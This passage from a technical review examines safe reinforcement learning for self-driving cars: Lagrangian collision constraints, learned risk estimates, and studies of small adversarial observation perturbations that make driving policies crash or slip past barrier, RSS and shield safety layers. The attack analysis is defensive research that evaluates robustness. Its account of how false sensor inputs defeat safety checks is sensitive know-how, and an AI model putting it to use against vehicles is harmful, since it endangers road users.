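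$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\lambda\ge0} L(\pi,\lambda).$$

In practice, algorithms reverse the order of optimization and solve $\min_{\lambda\ge0}\max_{\pi} L(\pi,\lambda)$. Under standard conditions, the two problems have the same optimal value if the designer can choose randomly among policies and at least one policy has a cost strictly below the limit. A neural network trained for a limited time only approximates that solution.

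The reversed problem is easier because it splits into two familiar steps. For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ does not depend on the policy, so maximising $L$ is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r_t - \lambda c_t.$$

The multiplier is thus a collision penalty, like the ones that designers choose by hand, but the algorithm adjusts it. The derivative of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(J_C - d)$. Since the algorithm minimises over $\lambda$, it moves in the opposite direction:

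$$\lambda \leftarrow \big[\lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big]_+ ,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The penalty rises when the policy causes too many collisions and falls when it causes fewer than the limit allows. The designer specifies an acceptable collision rate instead of guessing which penalty will produce it.

### A worked example of the multiplier

Suppose training can produce only two policies, collisions are limited to 1% of drives, and there is no discounting. The fast policy earns 12 points per drive and collides in 5% of drives, while the careful policy earns 11 points and collides in 0.5%.

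With $\lambda = 10$, the fast policy scores $12 - 10\times0.05 = 11.5$ and the careful one $11 - 10\times0.005 = 10.95$, so the algorithm prefers the fast policy. That policy exceeds the limit by 0.04. With a step size of 50, which keeps the arithmetic short, the multiplier becomes

$$10 + 50\times(0.05-0.01) = 12.$$

The fast policy still scores higher at 12, and the multiplier keeps rising by 2 per update. The two scores are equal at $\lambda \approx 22.2$, so training switches to the careful policy when the multiplier reaches 24. The careful policy's collision rate is 0.005 below the limit, so each update lowers the multiplier by 0.25. After eight such updates, the multiplier is back at 22, and training returns to the fast policy for one update.

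The cycle then repeats, with one update for the fast policy and eight for the careful one. The average collision rate over the cycle is

$$\frac{0.05 + 8\times0.005}{9} = 0.01,$$

which is exactly the limit. The average is correct, but the engineer installs a single network, not the average of all the networks that appeared during training. If training stopped during the wrong update, the car would receive the policy with a 5% collision rate. Real networks change gradually instead of switching between two policies, and a smaller step size makes the swings less abrupt, but the collision rate of the final network still needs its own test.

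An algorithm also does not know the true collision rate, as this example assumes. It usually trains a second value network, the cost critic, to estimate the future cost of each action, just as the ordinary critic estimates future reward. When the policy network updates, it favours actions with a high value of

$$Q_r(s,a) - \lambda Q_c(s,a).$$

Suppose that accelerating has an estimated future reward of 9 and an estimated collision cost of 0.08, while braking has a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.01. Each action's score is its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost. With $\lambda = 10$, accelerating scores 8.2 and braking 7.9. With $\lambda = 20$, the scores are 7.4 and 7.8, so training pushes the policy towards braking. If the cost critic underestimates the danger of accelerating, training can still favour accelerating even with the correct multiplier.

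The multiplier can also change very slowly. Fan and colleagues, who combine such constraints with adversarial training, use a step size of 0.00005 and a cost limit of 0.01. Training lasts 3,000 episodes of at most 30 steps each, for a maximum of 90,000 steps. If the multiplier starts at zero and the algorithm updates it once per step, an estimated collision cost of 0.1 throughout training would raise it to only about 0.4, and a cost of 1 would raise it to about 4.5. Their reward already includes a collision penalty of 1, so the constraint might add little with these settings.

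### Choosing a penalty large enough in advance

*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* also derives a penalty that is large enough to give every trajectory that leads to a safety violation a lower return than any trajectory that stays safe. A similar calculation for the left turn shows how this works. The reward for speed is at most 1 per step, and a safe car earns at least 0, which it gets by standing still. The best unsafe trajectory drives at full speed and crashes on the last of the 30 steps. For a penalty $P$, its discounted return is

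$$\sum_{t=0}^{29}0.99^t - 0.99^{29}P \approx 26.0 - 0.747P.$$

This is negative if $P$ is more than about 35. The left-turn reward uses a penalty of 1, so a designer who wanted this property would have to make the penalty about 35 times as large.

However, the calculation ranks individual trajectories, not policies. Even though every crash scores worse than every safe drive, a policy that sometimes crashes can have a higher average than one that never does. With a penalty of 35, for example, a policy that earns 12 points per drive from speed and crashes on one drive in ten still averages at least 8.5 points, far more than a parked car. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* claims that its penalty prevents unsafe policies from dominating the learning process, but the ranking of trajectories alone does not establish this.

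### Results on the left turn without attacks

Fan and colleagues tested a Lagrangian policy and the fear model on the unprotected left turn. The Lagrangian policy, SAC_Lag, adds a safety constraint to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm. The table gives the results with accurate observations.

| Policy | Success rate | Collision rate | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 0% | 13.05 m/s |
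| SAC | 100% | 0% | 13.11 m/s |
| TD3 | 74.4% | 22.3% | 13.04 m/s |
| SAC_Lag | 100% | 0% | 13.12 m/s |
| Fear model | 100% | 0% | 12.76 m/s |

The constraint did not slow SAC_Lag, which completed every turn and drove as fast as ordinary SAC. The fear model was about 2.7% slower than SAC. But PPO and ordinary SAC also had no collisions, so this test cannot show any safety benefit from the constraint or the fear signal. A constrained version of TD3 would have been more informative, since TD3 crashed in more than a fifth of its drives.

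The similarity between SAC and SAC_Lag is expected. When a policy's estimated collision cost is below the limit, the multiplier falls towards zero and SAC_Lag becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. The constraint changes the policy only if the policy would otherwise exceed the limit.

Fan and colleagues also plotted the accelerations that each policy chose during one drive. SAC and SAC_Lag varied acceleration widely in the first ten steps, before the car entered the intersection, while the fear model kept it much steadier. SAC_Lag's collision constraint does not penalize uneven acceleration unless it leads to a crash. One drive is too little evidence of a general difference between the methods, but it shows that two policies with the same collision rate can approach the intersection differently.

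Without adversarial perturbations, the results for learned risk estimates are therefore uneven. Baheri and colleagues' comparison is evidence that a learned forecast can reduce collisions, and He, Wu and colleagues report an advantage over other methods on harder tasks. The left-turn test shows only that the fear model and a Lagrangian constraint can work without much loss of speed.

### Collisions that an average permits

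The limit in a constrained Markov decision process applies to an average over many drives, so a policy can satisfy it and still crash. If the limit is a 1% chance of collision per left turn, a car that makes five left turns a day could have about 18 collisions a year without exceeding it. A designer can choose a lower limit, but an algorithm that counts collisions then has the rarity problem that Liu and Feng describe. The algorithm records almost no collisions, so it can keep lowering the penalty even when the true collision rate is above the limit.

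An average collision rate can also hide a concentrated risk. Suppose that 2% of left turns involve an oncoming car that drives much faster than the others. A policy that crashes in half of these turns and never crashes otherwise has an overall collision rate of 1%. It would meet a 1% limit even though it is clearly unsafe when a fast car is oncoming.

A constraint on an average allows a policy to take a risk on one drive for more reward, as long as its other drives are safe enough to keep the average within the limit. Barrier functions and shields avoid this problem because they impose a condition in every state. If their assumptions hold, a record of safe drives does not allow the car to take a risk on the next one.

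### Errors outside the training data

A learned risk estimate is most reliable in situations that resemble its training data. For a linear boundary it is possible to calculate what happens elsewhere. Suppose a car can brake at 4 m/s² and approaches stationary traffic. It needs 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s and 112.5 m to stop from 30 m/s. A straight boundary through these two points requires a gap of

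$$d > 5v - 37.5.$$

At 20 m/s, the boundary requires a gap of 62.5 m, although the car needs only 50 m to stop. At 35 m/s, it requires 137.5 m, but the car needs about 153 m. If the gap is 140 m, the boundary classifies the situation as safe, yet a car that immediately brakes at 4 m/s² still hits the traffic at about 10 m/s. Tests between 10 and 30 m/s would not reveal this error, because the boundary is cautious in that range.

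A neural network can represent a curved boundary, but its errors outside its training data are harder to predict. Baheri's predictor, for example, learned from the driving of an already trained policy, which presumably avoided many of the dangerous situations that a new policy gets into early in training. The predictor also receives no information about what the new policy will do after the current manoeuvre, so its forecast reflects how the recorded policy usually continued. If the new policy drives differently, the forecasts can become less accurate while the algorithm is using them to assign penalties. Baheri and colleagues suggest retraining the predictor with fresh data, for example after every 100 episodes, but leave this to future work.

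The fear model deals with part of this problem by treating uncertainty as dangerous. In an unfamiliar situation, separately trained world models often make different predictions, and this disagreement can raise the fear signal even when no model predicts a collision. This can fail because models trained on the same data may make the same mistake. For instance, if none of the recorded drivers ran a red light, all the models may confidently predict that crossing traffic will stop.

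A policy trained under a penalty can also fail on an unfamiliar road, as Xu and colleagues' barrier-trained policies did when they drove on a second map without a safety layer. A training constraint cannot correct such errors while the car is driving, because the multiplier is fixed after training and the cost critic does not check the car's next command. A designer could keep the cost critic in the car and use it to reject actions, but it would then be an additional safety layer.

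## What perturbed observations do to learned driving policies

Most of the results so far come from tests with unperturbed observations. In simulation, small perturbations to the observations have made several kinds of driving policy crash in most episodes, including policies trained with a cost limit or a fear signal.

### What the adversary knows and may change

A threat model states what an adversary wants to achieve, what it knows and what it can change. *Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024) defines one for driving policies. The adversary tries to cause a safety violation such as a collision. It can read the policy's observations and actions and add a bounded perturbation to the observations, but it cannot change the actions, the network or the road. The paper calls the attack black-box because the adversary does not know the network's structure, weights or gradients.

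Two later studies by the same group, *Sharpening the Spear* (June 2025) and *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (October 2025), assume an attacker with more knowledge. Both calculate perturbations from the gradient of the driving policy, which measures how much the policy's action changes when each entry of the observation changes slightly. The attacker therefore needs the network itself or a close copy. Keeping the network secret may not help much, however. In the 2024 study, Fan and colleagues report that their attack caused collisions in more than 90% of episodes in most settings, with about three perturbed steps per episode.

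The threat model also limits how often the adversary may act. In a left turn, false observations matter most during the few seconds in which the car crosses the intersection. Perturbing every step is therefore largely wasted effort, and it makes the attack easier to detect. The 2024 and June 2025 studies use the limits

$$o'_t = o_t + x_t\,\delta_t,\qquad \|\delta_t\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\qquad \sum_t x_t\le\Gamma.$$

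Here $x_t$ is 1 if the adversary perturbs step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\Gamma$ is the largest number of steps it may perturb in one episode. The October 2025 study sets no such limit, so its adversary may perturb every step.

Fan and colleagues also score attacks by efficiency, which favours fewer perturbations. In *Sharpening the Spear*, the score is the collision rate multiplied by $e^{-0.05n}$, where $n$ is the average number of perturbed steps. An attack that perturbs all 30 steps and always causes a collision scores 0.22, while one that perturbs three steps and causes a collision 90% of the time scores 0.77. *Less is More* claims an efficiency at least 130% higher than that of an unlimited attack, but its attack does not necessarily cause more collisions.

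The adversary's goal also affects the results. Many earlier attacks tried to reduce the policy's reward or to change its action as much as possible. Driving rewards usually include speed and often comfort, so an attack on reward can succeed by making the car slow or jerky. Fan and colleagues instead train a second network as the adversary and reward it only for collisions. This network learns to maximise its reward over the whole episode, so it can apply a perturbation that has no visible effect at first but contributes to a crash several steps later.

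All these attacks directly change the numbers fed into the policy. The experiments do not show how an attacker could do this in a real car, or whether a physical attack on the car's sensors could control those numbers as precisely.

### Collisions from a few false observations

In *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan and colleagues attacked policies trained with PPO, SAC and TD3 on two SUMO tasks, an unprotected left turn and an on-ramp merge. None of the policies had a safety layer. The adversary could perturb at most four steps in an episode of up to 30, with ε = 0.05.

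| Policy and task | Collision rate, clean | Collision rate under attack | Average number of perturbed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, left turn | 2% | 63.7% | 3.1 |
| PPO, merge | 0% | 82.5% | 2.7 |
| SAC, left turn | 1% | 81.2% | 2.7 |
| SAC, merge | 1% | 70.3% | 3.0 |
| TD3, left turn | 1% | 80.5% | 2.9 |
| TD3, merge | 0% | 56.0% | 3.1 |

Policies that crashed in at most 2% of clean episodes crashed in more than half once an adversary falsified about three observations. The clean results did not reveal this vulnerability or predict which policies would be most affected. PPO and TD3 both merged without collisions in clean tests, but their collision rates under attack differed by more than 26 percentage points. The attack results are averages over five independently trained adversaries.

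As in their October study, Fan and colleagues do not report how they scaled the observations. If they divided distances by 200 m, the range within which the policy observes other vehicles, ε = 0.05 would allow an error of 10 m.

The measured collision rate also depends on the adversary's skill. The attack in the table learned partly by imitating earlier successful attacks. When Fan and colleagues trained an adversary without this guidance, against the same driving policies and under the same limits, it caused collisions in only 39.2% of TD3's left turns instead of 80.5%. In the merging task, the unguided adversary did better against TD3, with a collision rate of 65.5% instead of 56.0%. An attack result is therefore a lower bound on the damage that the best adversary could do, and a low collision rate may mean either that the policy is robust or that the adversary trained badly.

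In another test, the imitation policy on its own, with four perturbed steps, caused collisions in 16% of PPO's merges at ε = 0.05 but 8% at ε = 0.1. The larger bound permits every perturbation that the smaller one permits, so the best possible attack cannot cause fewer collisions under it. The lower rate must come from a poor choice of perturbations or from chance.

In their review of earlier work, Fan and colleagues write that safety checkers, safety constraints and human feedback "may fail to ensure the robustness and safety" of a policy under adversarial perturbations. Their experiment does not test this claim, because none of the policies they attacked used these methods, but the October study tests part of it.

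### Constrained and fear-model policies under attack

In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan and colleagues attacked five policies on the unprotected left turn. These included SAC_Lag, whose training limits the expected collision cost, and the fear model, which learned to avoid situations it predicted to be dangerous. The table gives the success rates and their reported spreads.

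| Policy | Clean | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 41.30 ± 31.47% | 3.50 ± 0.82% | 1.00 ± 0.50% |
| SAC | 100% | 99.20 ± 0.45% | 35.38 ± 19.76% | 6.50 ± 6.95% |
| TD3 | 74.40 ± 15.11% | 57.00 ± 22.14% | 3.38 ± 1.65% | 5.33 ± 0.58% |
| SAC_Lag | 100% | 98.50 ± 0.79% | 16.75 ± 1.32% | 4.83 ± 3.69% |
| Fear model | 100% | 90.40 ± 2.51% | 50.25 ± 0.65% | 7.00 ± 0.50% |

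At ε = 0.05, no policy in the table completed more than 7% of its turns on average. Two adversarially trained policies from the same comparison, not shown in the table, did much better at this bound.

The differences at ε = 0.03 are more informative. The fear model succeeded in about half of its turns and SAC_Lag in about a sixth. Plain SAC scored 35.38%, higher than SAC_Lag, although the two differ mainly in the safety constraint. That gap of 18.6 points is smaller than SAC's spread of 19.76, so it does not establish that the constraint made the policy more vulnerable, but the experiment also gives no evidence that the constraint helped. The fear model's lead over plain SAC is also smaller than SAC's spread, so only its lead over SAC_Lag is clear.

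Some of the spreads are suspiciously small. If a policy has a 50% chance of success in each of 200 independent episodes, its success rate will vary by about 3.5 points from one batch to the next by chance alone. The fear model's reported spread at ε = 0.03 is only 0.65 points. The repeated tests may have used the same traffic, in which case the spreads understate how much the results would change with different traffic.

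The study's text does not always match its table. The text reports clean success rates above 90% for all three standard algorithms, but the table lists 74.40% for TD3. The text also describes SAC_Lag and the fear model as more resistant than the standard algorithms, which the table only partly supports. Both completed more turns than PPO at every bound, and more than TD3 at ε = 0.01 and 0.03. But SAC_Lag completed slightly fewer than TD3 at ε = 0.05, and plain SAC did better than SAC_Lag at all three bounds and better than the fear model at ε = 0.01.

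Some failed turns ended without a collision. At ε = 0.03, TD3 collided in 45.25% of episodes and succeeded in 3.38%, so about half ended in neither. Its average speed fell from 13.04 m/s in clean tests to 8.20 m/s under attack. The other four policies drove faster under attack. The fear model's average speed, for example, rose from 12.76 to 13.45 m/s. These increases are consistent with an attack that makes cars enter the intersection when they should slow down, but episodes that end early in a crash can also have a different average speed.

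Fan and colleagues followed one attacked episode step by step at ε = 0.05. The perturbations strongly changed the actions of SAC and SAC_Lag as the car approached the intersection, a stretch where both policies also varied their acceleration widely without an attack. The fear model's actions changed little on the approach, but all three policies crashed while crossing, at around steps 15 to 20. Many small changes in acceleration had gradually shifted the cars' position and timing enough to cause the crashes.

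They also measured how much each policy's action changed when they perturbed five sample observations. TD3's actions changed the least of the five policies in the table, yet it completed only 3.38% of its turns at ε = 0.03. These results are compatible because five observations cover very little of the driving task, and the perturbations applied to them were probably smaller than the attack at ε = 0.03. Their size was at most 0.1, while an attack that changes twenty entries by 0.03 each has a Euclidean size of about 0.13.

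The effect of an attack also varies with traffic. The main test used an arrival probability of 0.5 vehicles per second. In another test, with a stated probability of 0.07, the fear model's success rate fell from around 80% to below 10% as the perturbation bound increased.

All the results in the table come from one manoeuvre in one simulator. The June and October studies have the same lead author and similar set-ups, so they do not confirm each other independently. The October study describes its "safe RL" category as including safety checkers, but neither SAC_Lag nor the fear model has a checker that can reject an action while the car drives. Its results therefore show how two training methods performed under attack, not how a runtime safety layer would perform.

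### Why higher reward can mean more danger

Three years earlier, Liu, Guo and colleagues had found a reason why policies trained with a cost limit can be easy to attack (*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, 2022). The two policies from the earlier multiplier example illustrate it. The fast policy earns 12 points per drive and collides in 5% of drives, while the careful one earns 11 points and collides in 0.5%. The collision limit is 1%.

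Suppose the car can choose at random between the two policies at the start of each drive. If it drives fast on one drive in nine, the same proportion as in the example's training cycle, its collision rate is exactly 1% and it averages about 11.1 points. This is the optimal constrained policy, because no other mixture within the limit has a higher average.

Liu and colleagues call a policy *tempting* if it earns more than the optimal constrained policy. Driving fast every time is tempting because it earns 12 points. Every tempting policy breaks the limit, because no policy that respects the limit can earn more than the optimal constrained policy.

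When a tempting policy exists, the optimal constrained policy has a cost exactly equal to the limit. If the limit is a 1% collision rate and a policy is below it, the designer can raise the average reward by choosing at random, at the start of each drive, between that policy and the tempting one. The designer can use the tempting policy more often until the collision rate reaches 1%, so a policy below the limit cannot be optimal. The proof relies on this random choice, but Liu and colleagues note that in most environments an ordinary policy can also reach the limit exactly.

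This leaves the optimal policy with no safety margin. If false observations cause even a few additional collisions, its average exceeds the limit.

It also means that an adversary can make the car less safe by increasing its reward. If false observations raise the average reward above 11.1 points, the car is behaving like a tempting policy, so its collision rate must be above 1%. In the extreme case, the false observations make the car drive fast every time, and it earns 12 points while colliding in 5% of drives. An operator who monitored only speed and travel times would see an improvement. An adversary that reduces the reward may instead keep the car out of danger by making it slow down.

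The argument applies only if the perturbation bound is large enough for the reward to rise. It also concerns the optimal constrained policy, which a trained network only approximates.

The left-turn task used by Fan and colleagues may not be a tempting problem. Plain SAC had no cost limit, yet it completed every unperturbed turn without a collision, which suggests that the behaviour with the highest reward was already safe. SAC_Lag's poor results under attack therefore probably have more to do with how strongly its network reacts to small changes in the observation than with a higher reward for unsafe behaviour.

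### A bound on the harm from one false observation

Liu and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the damage from perturbing a single observation. Let $V_c(s)$ be the expected discounted cost from state $s$ onwards with accurate observations, and $\tilde V_c(s)$ the same cost if the adversary falsifies only the observation in $s$. Then

$$\tilde V_c(s)-V_c(s)\;\le\;2L\varepsilon\left(p_sC+\frac{\gamma C}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

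The factor $2L\varepsilon$ limits how far the adversary can change the policy's action probabilities, where $L$ measures the policy's sensitivity to its input. If two observations differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the total variation distance between their action probabilities is at most $L\varepsilon$. The absolute changes in probability add up to twice this distance, so their sum is at most $2L\varepsilon$.

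The bracket is an upper bound on the cost of a bad action. $C$ is the largest possible cost in one step, and $p_s$ is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state at the next step. The second term uses $C$ as the cost of every step after that.

With $L$ = 1, ε = 0.05, $p_s$ = 0.2, $C$ = 1 and $\gamma$ = 0.99, the bound is

$$2\times1\times0.05\times\left(0.2+\frac{0.99}{0.01}\right)=0.1\times99.2=9.92.$$

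The largest possible discounted cost is $1/(1-0.99)=100$, so a single false observation can add at most about a tenth of that maximum. Halving either $L$ or ε halves the bound. Liu and colleagues infer from $p_s$ that a policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. This is sensible advice, but it hardly affects the bound here, since setting $p_s$ to zero only lowers the bound from 9.92 to 9.90. Nearly all of the bound comes from the assumption that one bad action can lead to the maximum cost at every later step.

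The bound is also looser than necessary. A total variation distance of 0.05 means that at most 5% of the action probability can move to worse actions. Since costs are never negative, the added cost cannot exceed 0.05 × 99.2, or about 5.

In most driving tests a collision ends the episode and incurs a cost of 1, so the total cost cannot exceed 1 and a bound of 9.92 is useless. By the same reasoning, with $L$ = 1 and ε = 0.05, each false observation can raise the probability of a collision by at most 5 percentage points, and four can raise it by at most 20. In *Sharpening the Spear*, up to four false observations raised collision rates by 56 to 82.5 percentage points, so the policies in that study must have been much more sensitive than $L$ = 1, at least in some situations. For a policy that always outputs the same acceleration for the same observation, as TD3 does in testing, no finite $L$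 may exist, because any change in acceleration, however small, counts as a total variation distance of 1.

For an adversary that perturbs every step, Liu and colleagues prove a second bound,

$$\kappa+2L\varepsilon C\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{4\gamma L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\left(\max_s p_s+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $\kappa$ is the cost limit. They call it tight because it equals $\kappa$ when ε or $L$ is zero. With the numbers above and a largest $p_s$ of 0.2, however, it is about 20,600, while the cost can never exceed 100. Even with $\kappa$ = 0, the bound drops below 100 only if ε is less than about 0.0025. It therefore gives no useful guarantee for perturbations of the size that Fan and colleagues tested.

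### Attacks on constrained robot policies

Liu and colleagues used simulated robots rather than road vehicles, training a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant" on two tasks. In the Run task, the robot earned reward for moving fast between two boundaries and incurred a cost whenever it crossed a boundary or exceeded a speed limit. In the Circle task, it earned reward for following a circle but incurred a cost outside a safe zone narrower than the circle. Both tasks were designed so that breaking the rules brings more reward.

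The policies were trained with a Lagrangian version of PPO and an average cost limit of 5 per episode. The attacks used ε = 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots. One attack used false observations that maximised the estimated future cost, and the other used false observations that maximised the estimated future reward.

| Task | Clean reward / cost | Maximum-cost attack, reward / cost | Maximum-reward attack, reward / cost |
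|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 561 / 0.2 | 625 / 184 | 625 / 184 |
| Drone, Run | 346 / 0 | 340 / 79 | 359 / 79 |
| Ant, Run | 703 / 1.3 | 693 / 66 | 714 / 121 |
| Car, Circle | 447 / 1.3 | 248 / 39 | 296 / 89 |
| Drone, Circle | 707 / 4.6 | 153 / 24 | 122 / 20 |
| Ant, Circle | 187 / 4.5 | 186 / 67 | 232 / 81 |

All six policies stayed within the limit in clean tests and exceeded it by a wide margin under both attacks. In the car's Run task, the reward rose by 11% while the cost went from almost zero to 184 over 200 steps. The car was probably speeding for most of the episode, which the reward encourages. Costs in these tasks do not represent collisions.

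Liu and colleagues write that the maximum-reward attack maintains or increases the reward, but it did so in only four of the six tasks. The reward fell by about a third in the car's Circle task and by more than 80% in the drone's, so an operator could have noticed the attack in those two tasks from the reward alone.

In three of the tasks, the maximum-reward attack produced clearly higher costs than the maximum-cost attack, although in theory no attack can produce a higher cost than one that truly maximises it. Both attacks rely on learned estimates of future reward and cost, and neither finds the true maximum. Liu and colleagues suggest that the attack with the more accurate estimate does better.

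An older attack, designed by Zhang and colleagues for ordinary reinforcement learning, alters the observation to change the policy's action probabilities as much as possible. In the car's Run task, it cut the reward from 561 to 501 but left the cost near zero. An attack that directly minimised the reward had the same effect. A test with only these attacks would have made the policy look safe. In the drone's Circle task, however, the older attack produced a cost of 42, more than either new attack.

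Lagrangian SAC, the same type of method as SAC_Lag, had the same weakness. In the car's Run task, one version's cost rose from 0.3 without an attack to 168 under the maximum-cost attack. So a different research group, working on different tasks, had already found that a cost limit in training does not keep such a policy safe when its observations are false.

### What adversarial training achieved in 2022

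Liu and colleagues then trained policies under attack. Each policy chose its actions based on false observations throughout training, and the Lagrangian multiplier rose when the resulting cost exceeded the limit. They increased ε gradually because a strong adversary can stop a new policy from learning anything.

Training against attacks greatly reduced the costs. In the car's Run task, a policy trained against the maximum-cost attack had an average cost of zero under that attack and 0.02 under the maximum-reward attack, compared with 184 for the original policy. Training with random noise had almost no effect, leaving the cost under the maximum-cost attack at 183.8.

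Policies trained against the maximum-reward attack were safer, but they earned 11% to 49% less reward than the original policies in tests without perturbations. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a policy that must stay within its limits despite false observations has to keep a larger margin even when observations are accurate.

Liu and colleagues prove that a policy that stays within the cost limit under the true maximum-cost attack also does so under every other attack with the same ε. Their experiments show why this guarantee does not hold for a trained policy. In the drone's Circle task, the policy trained against their maximum-cost attack had a cost of 0.9 under that attack but 11.2 under the maximum-reward attack, more than twice the limit. The attack used in training had missed perturbations that the maximum-reward attack found. The policies trained against the maximum-reward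 attack also exceeded the limit under at least one attack in three of the six tasks.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with one from Zhang and colleagues, which penalises the policy if a false observation changes its action probabilities. In the car's Run task, the penalty reduced the cost under the maximum-cost attack from 184 to 13.8, which is still above the limit. In the ant's Run task, the cost was slightly higher with the penalty than without it. When Liu and colleagues combined the penalty with their own attacks, some robots hardly learned to move. They explain that the attack finds observations for which the policy would take more rewarding actions, while the penalty pushes the policy towards less rewarding actions for those same observations. This can stop the policy from learning the task.

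Each policy took between four hours and seven days to train, on tasks with no other traffic. Liu and colleagues warned that adversarial training could require too much computation for real applications and could be unstable on more complex problems.

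## Why a runtime safety layer can miss danger when its inputs are perturbed

Fan and colleagues attacked policies that drove without a runtime safety layer. They nevertheless expect safety checkers to be of limited help, because the checkers' designers typically assume a clean environment and false sensor inputs can make a policy accelerate suddenly, brake abruptly or leave its lane. But a safety checker exists to stop such actions, whatever their cause, so a misled policy does not by itself show that the checker fails. Whether it fails depends on the inputs the checker receives.

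### Which component receives the false observation

An adversary's false observation can reach the car in three ways.

| What the adversary falsifies | Policy's input | Safety layer's input | Layer's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the numbers sent to the policy | False | Accurate | Holds |
| An observation that the policy and the layer share | False | False | Can fail |
| The policy's sensors, while the layer has its own sensor | False | Accurate | Holds |

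A correct safety layer with accurate inputs keeps its guarantee even when the policy acts on false observations, because the proofs for barrier functions and shields assume nothing about how the policy chooses its actions. If the policy proposes to accelerate towards a car 32 m ahead, the layer blocks or corrects that command as it would without an attack. The adversary can still slow the car or prevent it from finishing its trip, since the layer may have to overrule the policy at every step.

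Even with accurate inputs, a safety layer can fail to prevent a crash if its rules are wrong. The RSS mask of He and colleagues never removes the "hold speed" action, so an adversary who misleads only the policy could make the car hold 15 m/s behind a slower one until they collide.

A safety layer that shares a false observation with the driving policy can reach the wrong answer even if it calculates correctly. *Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (Arnström and Teixeira, 2024) explains that a barrier-based filter protects a system while its state estimate is correct but can accept unsafe actions when the estimate is biased. RSS also depends on correct estimates, and *Vision Zero* (2019) lists sensing errors among the reasons accidents can still happen under RSS. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) adds that RSS can require extra distance to cover statistically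 known sensor errors, but the errors an adversary introduces need not follow those statistics.

Sharing an observation also makes the policy and the layer fail together. Suppose a policy proposes a dangerous action in one manoeuvre out of 100, and the layer misses one dangerous action in 100. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the car performs a dangerous action once in 10,000 manoeuvres. If the same false distance causes both errors, the rate can be as high as one in 100.

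Emergency braking in some production cars may rely on the same neural network predictions as the driver assistance system, while other models may have separate sensors for it (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*). Some vehicles switch emergency braking off while driver assistance is active.

### A gap of 32 m reported as 42 m

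In the earlier example, a car travels at 15 m/s, 32 m behind another travelling at 10 m/s. An adversary now changes the gap in the shared observation to 42 m.

The RSS check requires 33.5 m before it allows acceleration. It would block acceleration at 32 m, but it permits it at 42 m.

The barrier layer calculates $h = 42 - 30 = 12$ m instead of 2 m. Its condition becomes

$$-5-2a \ge -12,$$

so the highest permitted acceleration is 3.5 m/s². With the true gap, the limit is −1.5 m/s². If the policy proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s², the layer should make the car brake, but it passes the command unchanged.

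Equating an error of 10 m with ε = 0.05 assumes that the software divides distances by 200 m. The following table shows the effect of this scaling.

| Assumed scaling | Largest reported gap at ε = 0.05 | RSS check on acceleration | Barrier limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw metres) | 32.05 m | Blocks | about −1.5 m/s² |
| Divided by 100 m | 37 m | Permits | 1.0 m/s² |
| Divided by 200 m | 42 m | Permits | 3.5 m/s² |

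The RSS check changes its result abruptly when the error exceeds 1.5 m, while the barrier limit rises steadily, by 0.5 m/s² for every metre of error. With the 200 m scaling, an error of 1.5 m corresponds to an ε of 0.0075, which is smaller than any perturbation in the left-turn study.

False speeds have a similar effect. If the observation reports the front car's speed as 12 m/s instead of 10, RSS calculates a longer stopping distance for that car and requires a gap of only 30.75 m. The check then permits acceleration even though the observation correctly reports the gap as 32 m. The barrier limit rises from −1.5 to −0.5 m/s², and to 4.5 m/s² if the gap is also overstated by 10 m.

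Whether the car then crashes depends on what happens next. Suppose the 10 m error persists and the car follows RSS. It treats the situation as dangerous only when the reported gap falls to 33.5 m, at which point the true gap is 23.5 m. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car responds as slowly as RSS allows, the rear car is 10 m short of the distance it needs. It hits the front car at

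$$\sqrt{2\times4\times10}\approx 8.9\ \text{m/s}.$$

With the barrier layer, the same error may cause no crash. If the front car holds 10 m/s and the policy keeps outputting acceleration, the layer brings the car to a reported gap of 20 m. The true gap is 10 m, so the car follows at a distance of one second instead of two. The danger grows as traffic slows, because the layer now ensures only that the true gap is at least $2v-10$ metres, which is zero at 5 m/s. If the front car slows below that speed, the layer allows the policy to drive into it.

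These examples assume that the adversary overstates the gap. An adversary that attacks only the policy may change the input in another way, since a neural network can react to a change in almost any entry, sometimes in an unexpected direction. If a *shorter* reported gap made the policy accelerate, the layer would also receive that shorter gap and intervene sooner. To cause a crash through a shared observation, a perturbation must make the policy propose a dangerous action and make the layer accept it. The collision rates that Fan and colleagues measured therefore do not carry over directly to a car with a safety layer, even if that layer shares the policy's input.

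### Shields and learned risk estimates

A shield that predicts where other vehicles could go starts from their reported positions. In the earlier lane-change example, the layer of Krasowski and colleagues masks a lane change that would put the car 7 m ahead of a vehicle travelling at the same speed. If the observation instead places that vehicle 17 m behind, the layer finds no conflict, because the vehicle could gain at most 14.6 m during the 2.7 s prediction and the predicted set never reaches the car. In reality, the vehicle could close the 7 m gap in 1.9 s.

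A shield computed in advance can misidentify the car's state in its safety game when the observation is perturbed. In the earlier queue example, the shield must make the car brake when the queue is 112.5 m away. If the observation overstates the distance by 10 m, the car starts braking when the queue is actually 102.5 m away. It reaches the queue at about 8.9 m/s, the same speed as in the RSS example, because it again has 10 m less than it needs to stop.

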